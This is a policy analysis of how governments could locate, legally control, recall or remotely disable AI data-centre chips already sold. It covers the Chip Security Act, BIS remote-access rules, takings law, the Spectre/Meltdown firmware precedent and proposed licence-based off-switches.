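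Combining methods works better than relying on one. If satellites missed 30% of sites and electricity records missed 40%, the two together would miss 12%, provided their failures were unrelated (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12). But an owner trying to hide a site will try to evade both methods, so the failures would be related. Koopmanschap and Barten say hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Several proposed treaties would therefore let inspectors demand entry to a suspect building.

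### The ceiling of a million chips

Koopmanschap and Barten also use production figures to set an upper limit on how large a hidden cluster could be. Their total includes 15.7 million H100-equivalents with a known owning company and 4.5 million others, of which 1.12 million are in China and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for.

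The million is a judgement about what further research would find, and elsewhere Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. The 15.7 million is also an estimate. For AMD's chips, Epoch AI extends estimates from 2024 that assign most sales to Meta and Microsoft, and acknowledges that this adds uncertainty. It assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group because it has no evidence of significant sales abroad. A 5% error in the world total would be as large as the ceiling.

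The ceiling also applies to the stock at the end of 2025. If the unaccounted share stayed the same, it would have amounted to about 1.6 million chips by mid-2026, when the world total had reached roughly 32 million. A company in the records could also keep some of its chips at an undeclared site, and these would count among the 15.7 million.

A limit of one million chips at a single site is almost certainly too high. A million H100s would draw about 1,000 MW, a hundred times the level at which satellites already detect sites well. The same chips could be spread across 1,000 sites of 1 MW each, where the cooling equipment would look like that of a hospital or hotel.

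## The Chip Security Act and legal power over chips already sold

A government needs separate legal authority to act on a chip it has located. American export law already restricts what foreign owners may do with chips they bought years ago, and since November 19, 2026, renting installed chips to a new customer can be enough to require a licence. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress may pass before the end of 2026, would add checks on whether exported chips have gone to China. It would not let officials recall them, and no American or European regulator has a general power to recall data-centre chips.

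### Where the bill stands

On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the Chip Security Act the final approval it needed to be added to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act was still not law on December 4. Negotiators had yet to publish the combined bill, which both chambers must then pass and the president must sign. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one is likely to become law, though the White House often lobbies for changes at this stage.

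The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025. A House committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The full House then passed its defence bill on July 22, 2026, by 219 to 206 (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House bill lacked chip restrictions like those before the Senate. In November, the Senate's version included the Act and two other chip export bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had by then discussed the three bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

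*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) contains a full text of the Act, dated June 28, 2026, and proposed adding it to the House defence bill. The December wording may differ, although people familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the three bills had changed little.

### What the June text would require

The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism is a reliable way to check whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to any other country the Secretary of Commerce names. The Act covers the advanced chips that already need export licences for China, and computers containing them, if their makers design or market them for data centres. It excludes central processors, network-switch chips and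 all chips inside the United States.

Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The text allows four kinds:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it has accounted for all its chips and keeps secure control of them
- timed replies to a landmark server, using software or firmware
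- any other method that can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a country of concern

The company statements that the text calls "attestations" are promises by people, unlike the signed measurements that a chip produces. The Secretary could set different requirements by region and by company. For example, Microsoft might only have to account for its chips in Ireland, while a new reseller in Malaysia might have to accept timed checks and audits.

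The dates below assume that the president signs the bill on December 31, 2026.

| Time allowed | Date | What Commerce must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | July 29, 2027 | Report to Congress on the methods it plans to require |
| 270 days | September 27, 2027 | Propose regulations |
| 1 year | December 31, 2027 | Issue the final rule |
| 2 years | December 31, 2028 | Assess stronger methods, then repeat this yearly for three years |
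| 2 years after an assessment | End of 2030, for the first one | May require the stronger methods |

The original Senate bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, allowed only 180 days and required location verification in every covered product. The newer version allows more time and gives companies an easier way to comply. It is also more likely to work for old chips, since an auditor can count a chip that has no location software.

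The June text leaves Commerce to decide whether companies must report failed checks. The final rule "may" require them to tell BIS, the export-control office, when a check cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of the countries of concern, after a reasonable time for repairs. It could also require them to report attempts to disable or fool the check. If Commerce left these requirements out, companies would have no new duty to tell anyone about a failed check.

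The Secretary could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. This record might be more useful than the checks themselves, because no official register of AI chips exists today. The Secretary could waive any of these requirements after finding, among other things, that they burden American competitiveness too heavily, but would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

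### Chips exported before the rule

The main requirement almost certainly does not apply to a chip that was already abroad and stays with the same owner for the same purpose. It covers a product that "is exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred", so a transaction triggers the duty. The part on stronger methods is more explicit and applies them "at the time" of such a transaction. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that courts presume a new law does not reach past conduct unless Congress clearly provides for it, and nothing in the June text does so.

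A later transaction would bring an old chip under the Act, because the text has no exception for products first exported before it took effect. The Act defines an in-country transfer as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export-control law, does. That definition includes a change of user or use within the same foreign country.

| What happens to a chip exported in 2024 | Would it need a security mechanism? |
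|---|---|
| It stays with the same owner for the same use | No |
| The owner ships it to another foreign country | Yes, as a re-export |
| The owner sells it to a company in the same country | Yes, as an in-country transfer |
| The owner puts it to a different end use | Probably, as an in-country transfer |

Commerce could still exempt older chips, since the requirement applies only as far as it is consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress.

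Officials would have more power to look for chips already sold than to impose mechanisms on them. The Secretary could verify the owner and location of any covered product that "has been exported", which plainly includes past sales. But the power to demand information from companies refers to products "being exported". A company asked about a 2024 shipment could argue that it need not answer, though BIS may have other powers to compel an answer.

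Old chips would therefore come under the Act gradually, as honest owners sold or moved them, while newer chips made up a growing share of computing capacity abroad. The Act would have the least effect on chips already smuggled into China, since their holders would not report a resale.

### Kill switches and licences to operate

Nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct" the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Under another clause, the Act also may not be read as directing the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

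This wording removes any duty to require kill switches but does not forbid them. The text also preserves the Secretary's other export-control powers, and the yearly assessments must examine ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips. A later Secretary could try to argue that a lock on unauthorised use was a permissible stronger method. A court might well object that Congress had specifically said it was not asking for kill switches, so the argument would be a weak legal basis for a programme to disable chips.

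Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsors the Act, originally wanted to go further. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he was preparing a bill to track chips and to stop them from starting up unless they were licensed under export controls. Such a licence could be a signed file with an expiry date, which the chip would check whenever it started. A smuggled chip would not start after its file expired, even if nobody knew where it was.

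Operating licences would solve the hardest problem in a recall, because officials would no longer need to find undeclared chips. But they would work only on chips that already had the licence check, and a smuggler would not install firmware that added it. Whoever issued the licences could also shut down a law-abiding customer, by mistake or under political pressure. The June text does not include operating licences. Foster supports the Act anyway, and wrote in November that "it's time to get it across the finish line", The Korea Times reports.

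### The industry's objections

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman quotes a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American trade group for chip companies, that the proposed mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This objection was stronger against the 2025 bill. Under the June text, a stocktake can satisfy the law, and companies have long known how to do one. Nvidia further weakened the objection by requiring foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. Eastland notes that Nvidia belonged to the industry group that had called tracking untested.

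The former congressman's better argument is that chip buyers could turn away from American suppliers. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. He also points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

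The satellite case is a fair warning, but the column treats three bills as one. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. Those bills would stop sales, whereas chips covered by the Chip Security Act could still be sold. Huawei's growth in China is also weak evidence about buyers elsewhere, whom the Act would affect. Some of them may still object to American officials keeping a record of their chips.

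Supporters mainly answer that the present system is failing. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, said that any chip leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", according to Eastland. That goes further than the June text, which requires no tag. The text also requires Commerce to consider loosening export limits for chips with security mechanisms. If Commerce did loosen them, a seller might gain more customers from the Act than it lost.

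### What export law can already do to an installed chip

A controlled chip remains subject to American export rules after it leaves the United States, whoever owns it. The government can therefore impose duties that last beyond the sale.

The simplest way to keep legal power over chips after they are sold is to put conditions in the export licence. A January 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register allows some chip sales to China on condition that the recipient screens its customers and prevents unauthorised remote access. BIS can penalise a breach years after delivery. It can also suspend or revoke a licence, but this mostly stops chips that have not yet shipped.

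End-use rules ban supplying a product for certain purposes. The older rule on supercomputers and advanced chips, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, depends on what the supplier knows "at the time of export, reexport, or transfer". A seller that had no reason for suspicion at that time therefore does not break the rule if the buyer later changes its plans.

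The rule closest to a switch-off order is General Prohibition Ten, a long-standing part of the export regulations. It bars anyone from using, storing, selling, moving or servicing a controlled item that they know was involved in a violation. It is therefore illegal for a cloud company to keep running chips after learning that they were smuggled when it bought them, or for a repair firm that knows their history to fix them.

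BIS showed in 2026 how much depends on its choice to enforce such rules. Guidance that BIS (2026) issued on May 31 reminded exporters that advanced chips for companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies need a licence. The guidance added that genuine data centre operators that already held such chips and otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing them "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). That phrase suggests that BIS believes it can stop allowing continued use.

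### The rule of November 19, 2026

The newest rule deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad instead of buying them. BIS (2026) announced it on November 15 and, unusually, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. It took effect four days later, when the government published it.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power. A customer counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip capability. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. Four or five racks of Blackwell chips would exceed it.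 Capacity in separate data centres is added together if the centres share work as one system.

The rule also applies to chips that never move, because it treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as an in-country transfer that needs permission (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The company holding the chips must get that permission, even if it had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

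Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully imported 2,000 H100s in 2024 and rented them to European customers. In January 2027 it agrees to rent 800 of them to a subsidiary of a Chinese company. It now needs an American licence, even though nobody touches the hardware. Renting the subsidiary only 700 would keep the company under the limit, unless a linked data centre was also serving Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) both interpret the rule this way.

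Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient that a later change of use may need one. They are also supposed to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and a refusal to provide enough information counts as a warning sign. The end-use rule also applies to American-owned data centres abroad. The exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, and the supplier must report that use to BIS.

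Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that do not get one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule's text as quoted by Morrison Foerster. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. The restrictions would apply to future shipments, and the rule contains no procedure for removing chips already in these data centres.

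To enforce this rule, BIS needs to know who is renting a chip and who owns that customer, which location checks cannot show. That evidence is in contracts and company registers, and a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary.

### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS used to take the opposite view of rented computing, advising in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale notes that BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the agency power over such services, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not.

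BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already barred suppliers from exporting chips for Chinese companies to rent. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along without anyone noticing. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. If the claims stood, many chips already in Southeast Asia could have been exported in violation of the rule, and General Prohibition Ten might then apply to their continued use.

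BIS has a reasonable argument for its power over future changes of use, because Congress defined an in-country transfer to include a change in end use, and renting chips to a different kind of customer is arguably such a change. Its claim about past rentals is much weaker, because for years official advice to data centres supported the opposite view. Challengers would also face a procedural obstacle, because the 2018 law exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary court review of agency action. The AI Overwatch Act contains its own provisions on remote access, so the defence bill may settle part of the question.

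### Product-safety law

A recall order differs from an export restriction because it requires someone to repair, return or disable a product that its owner may lawfully hold. American recall powers cover only particular kinds of product. The regulator for household goods can act only on consumer products, which federal law defines as articles for personal use in places such as homes and schools. Cars and medical devices have their own regulators, but none of these agencies has authority over an accelerator in a data centre. If Nvidia's chips began to catch fire, workplace-safety inspectors could make an employer deal with the danger to staff, but whether the chips were recalled would depend on Nvidia and its contracts with customers.

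European authorities have more power over faulty hardware, though not over AI computing as such.

| EU law | What it covers | Could an authority recall data-centre chips? |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Consumer products | No |
| Low Voltage Directive, with the Market Surveillance Regulation | Electrical equipment, including most servers | Yes, for a serious electrical danger |
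| Cyber Resilience Act, fully applicable from December 2027 | Hardware and software that connect to other devices | Yes, for a significant cybersecurity risk, but generally not products sold earlier |
| AI Act | AI systems and general-purpose AI models | No |

The AI Act defines recall broadly, to include returning an AI system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it after customers have received it. "Withdrawal" only stops supply, as elsewhere in EU product law. But both definitions refer to an AI system, which produces predictions, content or decisions, and a processor alone does not do that. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider could comply by shutting off access to the model, and the chips could immediately be used to run something else.

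### Emergency powers

A president who wanted to seize or switch off chips in a crisis would need a law that allowed it. During the Korean War, President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that he had no authority to do so.

The most promising statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block the use of property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. That might cover chips in the United States that a Chinese company owned or rented. It would not cover chips that an American company owned and used itself. The president can confiscate foreign property only during armed hostilities or after an attack.

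Other laws fit less well. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill government orders first and decide how they allocate materials and facilities, so the president could use it to direct computing power to the military. But Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The Communications Act allows the president, in a war or under threat of one, to close facilities for wire communication and remove their equipment. Applying it to data centres would be a stretch because it was meant for telephone and telegraph networks, though data centres also send data over wires.

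European governments also have emergency laws. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. It suspended the order that November. A European state can evidently act quickly against a chip company, but the Dutch government used this law to keep chips available, so it would be an odd basis for removing them.

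### When the government would have to pay

The US Constitution's Takings Clause requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Whether it would apply to a chip recall depends largely on what officials did to the chips.

If the government took the chips, it would almost certainly have to pay for them. The Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the government must pay for personal property it takes, just as it must for land. That case concerned a farm programme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, nearly half of it in one year. Compensation is normally the market value and excludes lost business. At $34,000 each, the average price of Megaspeed's imports, a million chips would cost $34 billion. Used chips should be worth less, unless the recall itself made computing power scarce.

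The government might not have to compensate owners if it ordered them to switch off their chips. In 1942 it closed American gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war effort. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court denied the mine owners compensation because the government had restricted the mines without taking possession of them. In peacetime a court would probably apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action. Owners would have a strong claim under that test if the government permanently shut down chips that had no other use. Their claim against a resale ban would be weak, since *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers that let owners keep them.

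Courts have ruled both for and against governments that ordered property destroyed. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to cut down cedar trees that spread disease to apple orchards without paying for the trees. A government that considered AI chips dangerous would cite this case, but the cedars spread disease without their owners doing anything, while the danger from a chip depends on what its owner runs on it.

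The closest modern case involves bump stocks, attachments that make a semi-automatic rifle fire much faster. A 2018 federal rule ordered owners to destroy them or hand them in. An appeals court denied compensation in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021) because the owners had bought the devices subject to an existing ban on machine guns. The government could similarly argue that chip buyers have always known about export controls. That argument would help against a foreign buyer who broke those controls, but hardly against an American company that never exported anything. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court struck down the bump-stock rule because the agency had exceeded its authority under the statute. Chip owners might likewise do better to challenge the government's authority than to seek compensation.

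### Chips in other countries

American law can forbid a company in Malaysia to rent out its chips, but American officers cannot enter the building where the chips are kept without Malaysia's consent. BIS therefore relies on host governments to allow inspections. Under a 2022 policy, if a government blocks an inspection for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a warning list. After another 60 days, it can begin cutting the company off from American exports.

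Some host governments will help for their own reasons. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. The new BIS rule requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except those going to American-owned companies whose suppliers report the shipments. The rule also puts pressure on reluctant governments, because Commerce has raised the possibility of import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

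China has laws against complying with foreign restrictions. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach General Prohibition Ten, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without permission. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the warning might be breaking Chinese law. A multinational with customers in both countries could not safely satisfy both governments. The EU has a similar law, but it covers only specific American measures, mainly on Cuba and Iran, and not chip controls. In friendly countries, privacy and data-storage laws are more likely to cause trouble, and Huizenga's text directs Commerce to take them into account.

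Where the United States cannot enforce its rules directly, it can withhold support. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS published a list of about 100 aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in violation of export rules, and warned that anyone who refuelled or repaired them could also be breaking the law. This made the planes hard to use abroad, but Russian airlines kept flying at home with smuggled parts and parts taken from other aircraft. The Match Act would similarly require companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML to get American permission to service restricted chipmaking machines already in China. AI chips need less maintenance than aircraft, and an owner with thousands of identical chips has plenty of spares.

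Refusing future sales is stronger leverage, but it works mainly on companies that want more chips, as with Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement. Even those companies may see little need to comply if they can buy Huawei's chips instead.

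## Intel's Spectre and Meltdown updates and changing chips by firmware

A government with the legal power to change a chip still needs a technical way to do it. New firmware is the cheapest way, because nobody has to visit the chip or send it back. Probably the largest trial of this method began in January 2018, when Intel and other makers had to fix security flaws in processors already in use. The flaws, known as Spectre and Meltdown, went back about two decades, according to Barton (2018), in *SPECTRE and Meltdown To patch or not to patch?*

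### What the flaws were

A modern processor saves time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of fast memory. An attacker's program can use those traces to work out the contents of memory it has no permission to read. *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018) lists passwords, encryption keys and trade secrets among the data at risk. Manion worked at CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws. Shared cloud servers were especially vulnerable because they run programs from many customers on the same processor.

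Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory. Software companies could fix it by separating the program's memory from the operating system's more strictly. One form of Spectre, in which the attacker tricks the processor into guessing wrongly where a program will jump next, required changes to the processor as well. Intel made them through microcode, a layer inside the processor that translates a program's instructions into simpler internal steps. *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) explains that a maker can update this layer after sale to correct errors or add features. Intel's update added new instructions for controlling the processor's guesses, and software companies then had to rebuild their programs to use them.

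### From Intel to the owner

Google's security researchers told Intel about the flaws in June 2017. Intel worked on fixes with a small group of companies and planned to announce them on January 9, 2018, but news leaked and Google published on January 3. The US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws from that publication, according to Intel's (2018) letter to Congress.

The letter also explains that Intel could not update the processors itself because it sells mostly components and depends on its customers to get updates to computer users. Intel's *Microcode Revision Guidance* (2018) shows that Intel signs the microcode, lets customers test it under a confidentiality agreement and then clears it for general use. The computer maker adds the microcode to the start-up firmware for each of its models, and the owner installs that firmware. Microsoft told Windows users that they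 needed both its software update and new firmware, which might have to come from the computer's maker.

In early January Intel expected to have updates ready within about a week for more than 90% of the processor products it had introduced in the past five years. By March it had updates for all the affected ones, according to SecurityWeek's *Intel Shares Details on New CPUs With Spectre, Meltdown Protections*. These figures count products with an update available, not how many computers had it.

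The first microcode was also faulty. Fortune (2018) reported that on January 22 Intel told computer makers, cloud companies and other customers to stop installing it, because it made machines restart too often and behave unpredictably. According to the notice reposted by Firmware Security (2018), Intel had by then found the cause on two generations of processors and begun sending partners a corrected version to test. Microsoft warned that the instability could cause data loss. Other companies' fixes went wrong too. Manion reports that one Windows update stopped some computers with AMD processors from starting, and another let any user take complete control of the machine.

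Intel released a faulty update even though it had known about the flaws for seven months. The operator of an AI cluster would have good reason to test new firmware on a few servers first, since random restarts could ruin a long training run. A government that set a deadline for installing an update would have to allow time for such tests.

### What the updates cost in speed

Intel reported slowdowns of 2% to 14% on home and office computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Intel Patches for Meltdown and Spectre Cause More Frequent Reboots*. In its data-centre tests, slowdowns ranged from 4% for simulated share trading to 25% for one storage task, SecureWorld (2018) reported. Simakov, Innus and colleagues (2018) tested supercomputers in *Effect of Meltdown and Spectre Patches on the Performance of HPC Applications* and measured slowdowns of 2% to 3% for scientific programs running on one machine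 and 5% to 11% for those running across several.

*Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2018) reports tests on a supercomputer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with each part of the fix switched on and off. With all the software protections disabled, the new microcode still slowed an image-processing program by 19% and the training of a small neural network by 15%. Both ran on ordinary processors, not AI accelerators. The owner of an isolated machine with trusted users had little need for the protection, but would still lose the speed after installing the firmware to fix something else.

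A chipmaker could use this kind of bundling to get an unwelcome change onto AI chips, by shipping it with a repair that owners need. Owners would also weigh any lost performance. An update that cut the output of 10,000 accelerators by 15% would be equivalent to losing 1,500 chips, worth $51 million at the average price of Megaspeed's imports.

### How many machines got the updates

There seems to be no reliable count of the computers that received the fixes. About 70% of organisations had begun patching by January 18, according to a Spiceworks survey of 500 IT professionals reported by CIO Dive, but this could include organisations that had patched only one machine. A survey by the security company Barkly gives a better idea of progress. One month after Microsoft released its January update, a third of organisations had installed it on no more than a quarter of their machines. In the same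 survey, 22% of respondents, possibly including some from that third, said they might not patch at all where they expected a large slowdown. Barkly sells protection for unpatched computers, so it had an interest in such results.

Phones and tablets did worse in an early check. Of 100,000 devices owned by British employers, 4% had the security updates and 24% were too old to get them, according to Computer Weekly's *Most UK enterprise mobiles not patched for Meltdown and Spectre*.

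In April 2018 Intel listed twelve processor families, most of them out of production, that would get no microcode fix, according to Help Net Security's *Intel will not provide Spectre/Meltdown microcode updates for some processor families*. One reason was that the design of some processors made a fix impractical. A firmware campaign for AI chips could likewise leave some old models without an update, even if their owners wanted it.

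Some owners were right to delay installing the updates. Manion advised testing them thoroughly before putting them on industrial control systems, and thought individual users might gain little from them. But large service providers protected many customers at once by updating their own machines. This is encouraging for a security fix on AI chips, because five companies hold most of the computing power and would want their customers' data to be safe.

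### How firmware reaches an AI accelerator

Firmware for AI accelerators usually takes a similar route. Nvidia writes and signs the package, and server makers often test it before passing it on. The data centre's staff then load it, typically through a small management computer on the server's board, and restart the machine. A cloud company decides on updates for its whole fleet, and customers renting the chips have no say. Google designs and owns the TPUs in its data centres, and Amazon designs and owns the Trainium chips in its own, so neither has to persuade an outside owner to install an update.

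A security chip on the H100's board checks the firmware's signature and provides rollback protection, according to an Nvidia document quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024). The hardware stores a minimum version number that can only increase. Once an update raises that number, the chip rejects earlier firmware, even though Nvidia signed it.

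An owner who declines an update keeps a working chip, because the old firmware does not expire. Nvidia could withhold support or warranty cover, and later software might require the newer version. A chip with no outside connection also keeps working, and its owner can install the update from a portable drive. Nvidia would not know which version was running unless the owner supplied an attestation. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent can read a server's state but not change it.

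### Offline licensing

Offline licensing is a system of operating licences, like the one Representative Bill Foster proposed, in which each licence covers a set amount of computing. Researchers at CNAS and the research organisation RAND described the idea in January 2024. Petrie's April 2024 paper gives a minimal design that a firmware update could add to existing chips.

The licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs it with a private key. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an H100 running at 1.7 billion cycles a second just under a week:

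10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹ per second) ≈ 590,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

The firmware would enforce the allowance as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence with its own identity number, a valid signature and a higher licence number than any it has used before.
2. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and begins work.
3. The meter counts down with every clock cycle.
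4. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. Without one, it refuses to compute.

Chips without an internet connection could still use licences, since the owner could email their identity numbers to the regulator and carry the licence files back to the chips. The regulator could disable a chip by withholding its next licence.

The permanent record could be a problem on existing chips. Petrie suggests keeping it in spare fuses, tiny one-time switches in the hardware, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds left. If a chip had 50 and each licence used one, each licence would have to last more than five weeks to cover five years. Restarts would use up fuses faster, because the chip loses the rest of its allowance when it powers off. Longer licences would save fuses but let a stolen chip run for longer. Alternatively, the chip could produce a random number at each start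 and wait for the regulator to sign it, which would need no fuses but would make every restart depend on the regulator's reply.

### Which existing chips licensing could reach

Petrie's design needs a chip that checks firmware signatures, blocks old versions and has memory that the owner cannot easily alter. Nvidia's document implies that the H100 has all of these, but does not indicate how much of the memory is free. Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that the firmware could be on new and previously sold chips within a year.

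Owners would still have to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment for future export purchases. Honest companies that wanted more chips would probably agree, but chips already diverted would keep running on the old firmware. Licensing would be more useful against later thefts, because a chip stolen after its owner had installed the update would stop working when its licences ran out.

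The update would also have to be nearly free of mistakes. If Nvidia signed a release with a flaw in the licence check, owners who had not yet installed a later version could use the flawed one indefinitely. Nvidia made a comparable mistake in 2021, when it limited how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency and within weeks accidentally released software that removed the limit. Petrie thinks a licence check would probably be simpler than the mining limit, because it would not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

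Owners might also stockpile licences or tamper with the meter's wiring. Petrie expects physical attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) is more cautious, noting that makers do not typically design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that would deactivate chips moved to unauthorised places. It aims to reduce the number of working smuggled chips and does not promise perfect security.

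Progress since 2024 has been slow. In April 2026, Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing among the ideas that lack working prototypes. The closest commercial product Ansari mentions is Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features in processors they already have. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* names two companies with security products for AI hardware, Tamper Sec and Earendil, but says it is unclear how those products compare with the designs CNAS described.

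### Off-switches built into new chips

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that would be much harder to defeat but cannot be added to chips already made. Designers would scatter thousands of small circuits across a new chip, each controlling something essential, such as addition or the routing of data. Every circuit would generate its own random number and block its part of the work until it received a licence signed for that number. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy only about 0.5% of an H100.

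| | Licence check in firmware | Off-switch circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it could reach | Suitable chips already in use, if their owners install it | Only new chips designed to include it |
| Time needed | About a year, by Petrie's 2024 estimate | Years to design and make, and longer to replace older chips |
| What an attacker must defeat | One check | Thousands of separate circuits |
| Changing it later | Another signed update | Difficult, because the circuits contain the regulator's public key |

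Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest putting a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. This processor could block the chip if the owner failed to install new firmware on schedule, for example every three months, so owners could no longer decline updates and keep using the chip.

### The dispute over remote disabling

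On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a cut-down chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also cited claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely shutting down chips was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had such features, and Nvidia denied that it did.

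In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August, Nvidia argues that a kill switch would give hackers and hostile states a single point to attack, in chips used for medical scanning and air-traffic radar among other things, and would destroy trust in American technology. It likens a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia considers remote wiping of phones different because the feature is optional and the user controls it. It supports software updates, provided the user knows about them and consents.

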